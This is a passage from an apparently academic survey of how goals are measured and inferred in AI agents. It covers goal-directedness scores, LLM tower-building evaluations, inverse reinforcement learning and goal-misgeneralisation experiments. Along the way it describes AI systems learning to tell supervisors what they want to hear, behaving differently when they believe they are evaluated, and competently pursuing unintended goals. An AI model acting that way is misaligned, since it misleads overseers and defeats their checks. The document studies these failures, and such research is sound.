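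Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The maximally random policies choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly utility affects the choice. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best match is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and ½ and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In general, for a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability $p$, the score is

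$$\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that goes there 80% of the time scores about 0.19, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. The score measures how much evidence each choice provides that the cheese is related to the mouse's behaviour. Ten choices by the 80% mouse typically favour that hypothesis over random movement by about seven to one, compared with 1,024 to one for the mouse that always goes to the cheese.

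A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, and that anyone who wants to tell the two apart can give a negative sign to behaviour that does worse than chance.

Observers who don't know an agent's goal can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues made the target region larger in steps and scored an optimal policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because more policies did well and success became weaker evidence of a goal. The best score over all the utility functions they searched stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted it very well. A follower of Dennett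 could accept this narrower goal as the agent's own, but would have to drop it if someone blocked the nearest squares and the agent went to the others.

Instrumental goals can also look like final ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the delivery robot can affect the company's profits only through the number of parcels it delivers, it must appear at least as committed to delivering parcels as to making profits, even if its designers wanted only profits. An observer can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in what the system does today.

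The measure works only if the outcomes are chosen sensibly. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any system that never acts at random can get the top score for "doing exactly what it does". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They therefore doubt that scoring a language model's goals over the text it writes would reveal much. If an observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low.

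### Ability and effort

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor nose, or it might not care very much about cheese. An observer who records only where the cheese is and which way the mouse runs will give it 0.19 in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by measuring how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

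$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

$R$ is the system's average performance, $R_0$ is what it would achieve by acting at random, and $R_c$ is what it would achieve with full use of its abilities. If tests show that the mouse can smell where the cheese is only 80% of the time, it is doing as well as it can and scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is perfect, it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

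To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues simulated a world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had the model separately estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They compared the average height of these simulated towers, $R_c$, with the height of the towers the model actually built.

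In a second task, the model knew the height of each block and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

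No model showed full goal-directedness on the tallest-tower task or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

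A model's score could differ from its success at the task. None of the models solved the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but far too little to close the gap.

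The method assumes that a model understands how the smaller jobs fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this, although some needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. The scores are a poor guide to current systems because all eight models date from before May 2025 and the researchers left out reasoning models for often inventing the environment's replies.

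A low score may also reflect a second goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. "Build a good tower without taking many steps" would then describe the model better than "half-heartedly build a good tower", because it also predicts that the model will stop early on other tasks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured commitment only to the goal in the prompt.

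### Who chooses the description?

Each of these measures depends on choices by the observer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

If there is no cheese in the grid, they argue, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. The same is true if both directions lead into a black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives 0 in these cases, which seems right, because even if the mouse has a goal, its movements provide no evidence of it.

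Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now, secure it for later, or simply stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the description, and they see no general way to decide which conditions belong there.

The robot with two bays has the same problem. It looks erratic if the observer counts only deliveries and energy as outcomes, but single-minded if the observer also lets utility depend on the bay's colour. The mouse's score also depends on what information the observer includes. Suppose the 80% mouse always follows its nose, which is wrong one time in five. An observer who leaves smell out of the model gives the mouse a score of 0.19. Including smell raises the score to 0.69, because the mouse always does the best it can with what it smells.

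Other agents add to the difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese and the first turns away from it, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such calculations quickly become intractable. This limits what anyone can measure in practice, but they note that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

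Some researchers doubt that looking inside a network would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the weights determine what a network does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, the difference must be in the weights. The result suggests that different networks store the same task in different ways, and that this classifier could not find what they had in common. Researchers who probe the activity of a single network face an easier problem.

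Defenders of the measures can admit that goal attributions depend on the observer's choices without accepting that they are arbitrary. Once the observer has fixed the outcomes, the information, the rival hypotheses and the test situations, the system's behaviour determines the score, and a bad attribution will predict badly. Experiments can also settle many questions of detail. We can swap the pieces of cheese to find out whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters to us, we can use either. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical heuristics, provided researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

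This reply works less well for untested situations, which safety researchers care about most. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score describes a system only in the situations it meets. Two almost identical policies that differ in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the environment to see which proposed goals still predict behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how agents behave together in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. But this still requires choosing what to simulate, and they concede that people may use AI agents in ways that today's simulations leave out.

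### When failures follow no goal

If a goal is whatever description predicts best, it matters how much of a system's behaviour no goal could predict. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the *hot mess theory*, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving language models the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

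$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions many times, and both are wrong 10% of the time. The first always gets question seven wrong and the other nine right, so its incoherence is 0. The second gets each question wrong one time in ten, so its incoherence is 0.9 if we use squared error. We can predict exactly which question the first model will get wrong, but we can't predict when the second will fail.

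Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Across all the tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question or task. They split the attempts at each science question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, and the attempts at each programming task into those with more and fewer actions than usual. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though they succeeded about as often.

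Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that looks for the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

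Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world usually cannot do this, because it cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, knowing a system's goal helps someone taking the intentional stance to predict what the system will achieve when things go well, but is less useful for predicting what it will do when a long task goes wrong.

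However, a model with consistent aims can still produce inconsistent results. The models that measured each block too few times did so quite predictably, but the readings were random, so they would often have built a different wrong tower on the next attempt. Most of that error would count as variance, even though "it stops measuring too soon" describes its cause very well. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question may have a false belief rather than a goal of answering wrongly.

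Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit. They believe the training objective on their tasks closely matched the intended one, so the models had little opportunity to learn to pursue something else. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would make up most of the remaining error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. For example, a robot that had learned to value a full battery for its own sake would return to the charger more reliably as it became more capable. An observer taking the intentional stance would predict this failure well, as long as they had considered charging as a possible goal.

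## Whether behaviour can reveal the goal behind it

A robot that charges before every trip might value deliveries, a full battery or its dispatcher's approval, and any of these goals could be consistent with everything it has done. Researchers have studied this problem since the late 1990s and have proved several theorems showing how much uncertainty about a goal remains after observing behaviour.

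### Many rewards fit one policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as inferring a reward function from a policy that an agent computed from it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions remain possible if the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, and correctly assumes that the agent acts optimally.

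Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and let $P_a$ be the table when it takes action $a$ instead. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

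The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state, meaning the discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. Multiplying it by $P_\pi - P_a$ compares the expected value of the states the policy leads to with that of the states action $a$ would lead to. The policy meets the condition if no other action leads to states with higher expected value.

These inequalities almost always allow many possible rewards. Suppose the delivery robot has to go from the depot to either the hospital or the school and then stay there. If it goes to the hospital, the observer learns only that the hospital's reward is at least as high as the school's. Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy this condition, but so do 10 and 9, −1 and −5, or 0 and 0.

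Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the zero point and the unit differ. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule out an agent that cares about nothing. Amin and Singh call both *representational* ambiguities and think it reasonable to ignore them.

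They reserve the term *experimental* ambiguity for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in this environment but would produce different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also be slightly rewarding, so that the agent passes through it whenever this adds no extra steps. Both explanations fit the first maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent discounts later rewards by a fifth per step, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

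An observer who sees only the first maze needs something besides the behaviour there to choose between the explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards which explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting. The observer's choice therefore affects what they expect the system to do there.

### Choosing what to test

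Amin and Singh prove that well-chosen experiments can remove the experimental ambiguity completely. They first imagine an experimenter who can connect a fixed set of places in any way. To compare two places, the experimenter lets an agent in one of them stay there or move to the other. The experimenter finds the best place through a knockout tournament of these choices, and the worst through another.

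At each remaining place, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent switches from gambling to staying when $\alpha$ rises above 0.3, the place is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One environment can hold many of these choices, so about 21 environments are enough for 100 places and a precision of 0.01: seven to find the best place, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

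These gambles resemble the bets that Richens and colleagues used to uncover an agent's beliefs. Their tester knew the agent's goal and inferred its probabilities, whereas the experimenter here infers the goal by assuming that the agent knows the probabilities. If the agent wrongly believes that the gamble usually goes badly, the experimenter will overestimate how much it values staying.

Real experimenters have less power over the environment. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many single mazes and many settings of a standard method, and even the best combination misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. An experimenter can choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Amin and Singh prove that this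 strategy takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible one to guarantee nearly the same result.

The variety of environments seems to matter more than the agent's willingness to help. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which lets a person act alongside the machine that is trying to learn the person's goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that they consider only a single environment, so the ambiguity about the person's goal remains.

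An agent's mistakes can also help reveal its goal. If a robot always takes route A over route B, an observer can infer only that the robot values A at least as much as B. But if it chooses each route with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$ and takes A 95% of the time, A's value must exceed B's by ln 19, or about 2.9. Each value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, so this difference alone doesn't reveal the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching such an agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

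These results give the stable-goal view some support. If an agent has one reward function and pursues it well, a patient experimenter can find it. The methods could also show that an agent has no such function. For the two-bay robot, the constraints from the two bays would contradict each other, leaving only a reward that treats every outcome alike. A shard theorist would expect such contradictions to be common.

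To identify an agent's goal, the experimenter needs to observe it in situations where its possible goals would lead to different actions. Some of those situations may be too dangerous to create. In others, the experiment itself could change the behaviour, as it would with the model that added type hints only when it believed someone was evaluating it.

### Goals and irrationality

The experimenter in the maze assumed that the agent was acting optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without any such assumption. They had in mind an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people watching an AI.

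Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer's task is to split a policy into a planner and a reward function. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

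Suppose the delivery robot always takes the more reliable route. Each row of this table explains everything it does.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | Compares the routes and picks the best for its goal |
| Nothing | Produces this behaviour whatever the goal is |
| Do exactly what it does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoid doing exactly what it does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
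| Prevent deliveries | Compares the routes and picks the worst for its goal |

More observations cannot help, because all five rows predict the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The problem is worse than the one in the maze, where the two explanations predicted different actions once the walls moved.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given any planner and reward, a program can compute the resulting policy, and it needs only a few more instructions to build the second, third or fourth row of the table from that policy. These strange explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation.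 The fifth row is even easier to get from the first, since it only requires putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner.

A few extra instructions might still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Researchers have no agreed way to pick the right language, and the proof assumes one in which operations like negation are short.

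Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not claim to prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the strange ones. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This part of the argument is weaker for the delivery robot, which may well have a simple goal and a simple planner.

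Although all five rows predict the same actions, it matters which is true when the planner changes. Suppose engineers correct the robot's planner so that it always picks the best route for its goal. The robot will behave as before if the first row is right, but it will start preventing deliveries if the fifth is. Predicting what a more capable successor with the same goal would do also depends on which row is true. An AI that tries to help a person whose goals it has inferred faces the same problem. Whatever it does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

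This result is most troubling for the stable-goal view, which holds that one of the rows is true and the rest are false. The problem is no smaller for shard theory, because an observer must infer several values and when each is active. It is smaller for followers of Dennett, because the intentional stance assumes the system is rational, but simplicity alone cannot justify that assumption. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a mild form of this problem, because it gives the same score to a mouse that always flees the cheese and one that always reaches it.

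People infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, which we did not learn from observation alone. For example, we assume that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. One candidate assumption is that people act roughly rationally, with random errors. This fails when the errors are systematic, because a repeated mistake then looks like a preference. Assumptions that work for people may also work badly for an AI system, whose mistakes can be very different from ours.

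### Training has the same problem

If training scores only behaviour, it cannot distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to formalise this problem as *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two utility functions have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition.

Suppose on every training trip the delivery robot had to take its parcel to the hospital, which was also the only building in town with a red door. "Take parcels to the hospital" and "take parcels to the red door" make the same policies optimal throughout training. After training, the hospital paints its door blue and a bakery paints its door red. Every policy that is optimal for the red-door goal is now very bad for the hospital goal. Friedl and colleagues say that two such goals *substantially diverge*.

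They prove that if training may produce any agent that acts optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between two substantially divergent goals, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof is short:

1. Imagine a robot that pursues red doors optimally in all conditions, including new ones.
2. During training, its behaviour is optimal for red doors, and because of the ambiguity it is also optimal for the hospital.
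3. Training may produce any robot that acts optimally during training, so it may produce this one.
4. After the repainting, the robot competently delivers the hospital's parcels to the bakery.

The lemma shows that a perfect training score cannot rule out a misaligned robot, but not how likely such a robot is. Friedl and colleagues call training *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Their lemma therefore applies whether one training run in a thousand produces a robot that seeks red doors or 999 do.

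Developers can avoid the lemma's conclusion only if they know that their training method favours some perfect-scoring agents over others. Real methods surely do, since learning algorithms favour simple solutions, but "red door" may well be simpler for a network to learn than "hospital".

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. They describe an AI that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if the engineer's labels are always right during training, the AI might learn to report what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two goals lead to different reports when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The lemma implies that training that is indifferent between capable agents may produce an AI with either goal.

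A much stronger result holds when the feedback contains mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, an AI that predicts the engineer's labels will score higher in training than one that reports the truth. Every AI that is optimal for the training objective must then copy the engineer's labels, including the mistakes. The bad outcome is therefore certain for any fully capable agent, and its cause is a wrong training objective rather than ambiguity.

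The lemma is a problem for the stable-goal view because an agent can have a stable goal that nobody intended and that its training record does not reveal. The persona view has a similar problem. If an honest assistant and one that tells its supervisors what they want to hear would answer every training question identically, those answers leave the relative odds of the two characters where pre-training set them.

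### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal and correctly assumes that the agent is rational may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues show why with the medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Their observer has data on treatments, blood pressure and outcomes, and knows that the AI's goal is to achieve good outcomes.

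They assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the original environment. The AI could have learned any world model that fits the data. They call the AI *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can still rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

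In the example, the AI first treats patients of five equally common but hidden types. Each patient's blood pressure is naturally at level 0 or level 1. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Each cell of the table gives the outcome with treatment 1, then the outcome with treatment 2. The last two columns show the outcomes that two possible world models predict if another drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

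| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Original outcomes | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions for the original patients, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 2 for them. In the new situation, the predictions still match for types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure. They differ for the other three types, whom nobody has seen at level 1, so only an AI with the second model would switch to treatment 1.

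Bellot and colleagues' main theorem gives a test for whether the observer can rule out a decision. To test treatment 1, the observer assumes that treatment 2 would fail and treatment 1 would succeed for every patient whose outcome at level 1 is unknown. If treatment 2 still has the higher average, the AI will not choose treatment 1. Here treatment 2 averages 0.4, from types 1 and 4, while treatment 1 averages 0.8, with 0.2 from type 4 and 0.6 from the three unknown types. Treatment 2's average is lower by 0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1.

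Reversing the test gives treatment 1 a score of 0.2 and treatment 2 a score of 1, so the observer can't rule out treatment 2 either. The theorem also shows that a better method of analysing the same data would not help, because whenever the test fails, some world model fits all the data and makes the AI prefer the decision in question.

The problem would disappear if the new situation were more familiar. Of the patients who naturally have blood pressure at level 1, treatment 2 works for all and treatment 1 for half. If 90% of the original patients were at level 1, with the same success rates, treatment 2 would score at least 0.9 in the test and treatment 1 at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 2. At these success rates, the AI's choice is predictable whenever more than two thirds of the original patients are at level 1.

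Data from several environments also tighten the limits, if the AI is grounded in all of them. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody specifies how, Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour rules out nothing. This is because the AI might interpret the change in any way.

They also relax the assumption that the observer knows exactly what the AI values. Suppose the AI cares about its own measure of health, and when the official measure indicates a good outcome, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Treatment 2 might now lose by as much as 0.64 instead of 0.4. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, Treatment 2 might lose by 1, the largest possible difference. An AI that notices only large differences between its options is also harder to predict, because the winning treatment must then win by a wider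 margin. Even these relaxed assumptions don't cover Friedl and colleagues' red-door problem, because the hospital and the red door need not be related after training.

Some beliefs are even harder to infer. An AI might believe that a patient would have had a worse outcome if he had belonged to another social group and nothing else had changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's decisions and their results are always compatible with a belief that the patient's group makes no difference, so an observer who relies only on behaviour can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

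These results are a problem for anyone who relies on the intentional stance. In the medical example, an AI could reasonably come to believe either model from its experience, so asking what it ought to believe leads to two opposite predictions. The stable-goal view can explain afterwards why the AI switched treatments, but knowing the goal would not have been enough to predict the switch. Describing the AI by its character instead of its goal does not help, because two equally conscientious doctors could also hold different beliefs about the drug.

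### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Knowledge about how training selects among goals can supply what behaviour cannot. If $b$ is the behaviour during training and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are two possible goals, then

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid b)}{P(G_2 \mid b)} = \frac{P(b \mid G_1)}{P(b \mid G_2)} \times \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

If both goals predict the behaviour equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so a perfect training score leaves the odds unchanged. The odds then depend only on how often this kind of training produces each goal. Developers could estimate this by training many robots and testing them in towns where the hospital's door is not red.

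Supporters of shard theory and of the persona view claim they can estimate which goal a system has learned before anyone runs such a test. A shard theorist would ask what the robot was representing when it received its rewards. If it steered by the colour of the door, the reward strengthened that habit. A supporter of the persona view would ask which characters are common in the training text. Couriers who care about getting parcels to hospitals are far more common than couriers devoted to red doors, so on this account a robot run by a language model would probably learn the intended goal. This reasoning is less reassuring for the code example, because people who tell their supervisors what they want to hear are common in fiction and in life.

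Training history also makes some of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations less credible. A robot that wanted to prevent deliveries would score well only if its planner were also reversed, and it is hard to see why training would produce both reversals together. This argument relies on how learning works, and observing the trained robot could not replace it.

The other source of evidence is the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies only when training feedback depends on behaviour alone, and they suggest that researchers try feedback based on what happens inside the network. Bellot and colleagues similarly argue from their theorems that designing or inferring an AI's world model is important for making the AI predictable. If researchers could find out what the medical AI believes about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, they would know which treatment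 it would choose.

In a system like PlaNet, an engineer could test the transition model and the reward model separately. For most language models, researchers first have to decide which internal activity counts as a goal and which as part of the planner, and that decision requires assumptions. They can test those assumptions by intervening. For example, if they think they have found the robot's representation of the hospital, they can change it and see whether the robot goes somewhere else.

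## What agents pursue when the environment changes

Researchers can also change an agent's environment without changing its network. If two features always occurred together in training, separating them can show which one the system follows. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used this method in the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2021. The agents were small networks that played simple video games, and they were very different from current AI systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses one of them to explain goal misgeneralisation.

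### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

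The reward was correct throughout, and the agent's score fell after the coin moved. This failure therefore differs from reward hacking, in which the score stays high. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies reward hacking in simple grid worlds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it got coins only by accident.

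### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets a low reward in the new environment while still acting like an agent. For the second condition they use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. If $\tau$ is a path that the policy takes in the new environment, the condition is that, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

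So the path has to be more probable if the system is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed rule.

Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. They count it as able if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well. They call this definition provisional because it is hard to say what a network's abilities are. The system must also fail at the intended task and succeed at some other one. Friedl and colleagues also require the agent to be capable in the new conditions, so that its failure is not just incompetence.

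The two definitions from 2022 classify some cases differently. Suppose the coin is on a high ledge, and the agent can reach it only with a kind of jump it has never learned. The agent runs underneath and finishes the level. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the reward is low and the agent is clearly pursuing a goal. It is capability misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition, because brief tuning would not get the agent onto the ledge. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition seems better here, because although the agent may well be indifferent to the coin, its failure to get this one is no evidence of that.

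Neither definition requires the agent to represent its goal. Shah and colleagues say they were inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, and on their account a system's goals depend on its setting. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" were both goals of the agent in training, because its behaviour achieved both, but only "reach the end" was still a goal at test. Someone who believes the agent had one stable goal would instead say that it wanted to reach the end all along, and that moving the coin revealed this.

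### Cheese, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger in steps. The mice got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward.

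In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line. At test the mouse had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials (leaving out those where the red line was in its way). This is a failure if the designers wanted lines but not if they wanted yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

In the third game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

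The agent kept collecting keys after it had enough to open the chests, so it did not want keys only as a way to open them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about than chests because the agent came across them more often on the way to a reward.

Shah and colleagues found a milder version. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. They trained it in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in games of 200. Once the agent had destroyed the monsters, shields were no longer useful, but it kept collecting them even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between what they intended and a pure preference for shields. Shard theory would predict something like this if the sight of monsters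 had activated a shield-collecting tendency that was weaker without them. A single utility function that gives some value to both apples and shields would also fit.

In this example, the agent's own success changed the environment. The same thing happened in a game about chopping down trees, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first, every improvement at chopping increased the agent's reward. Once the agent became good at it, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

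### A misleading partner

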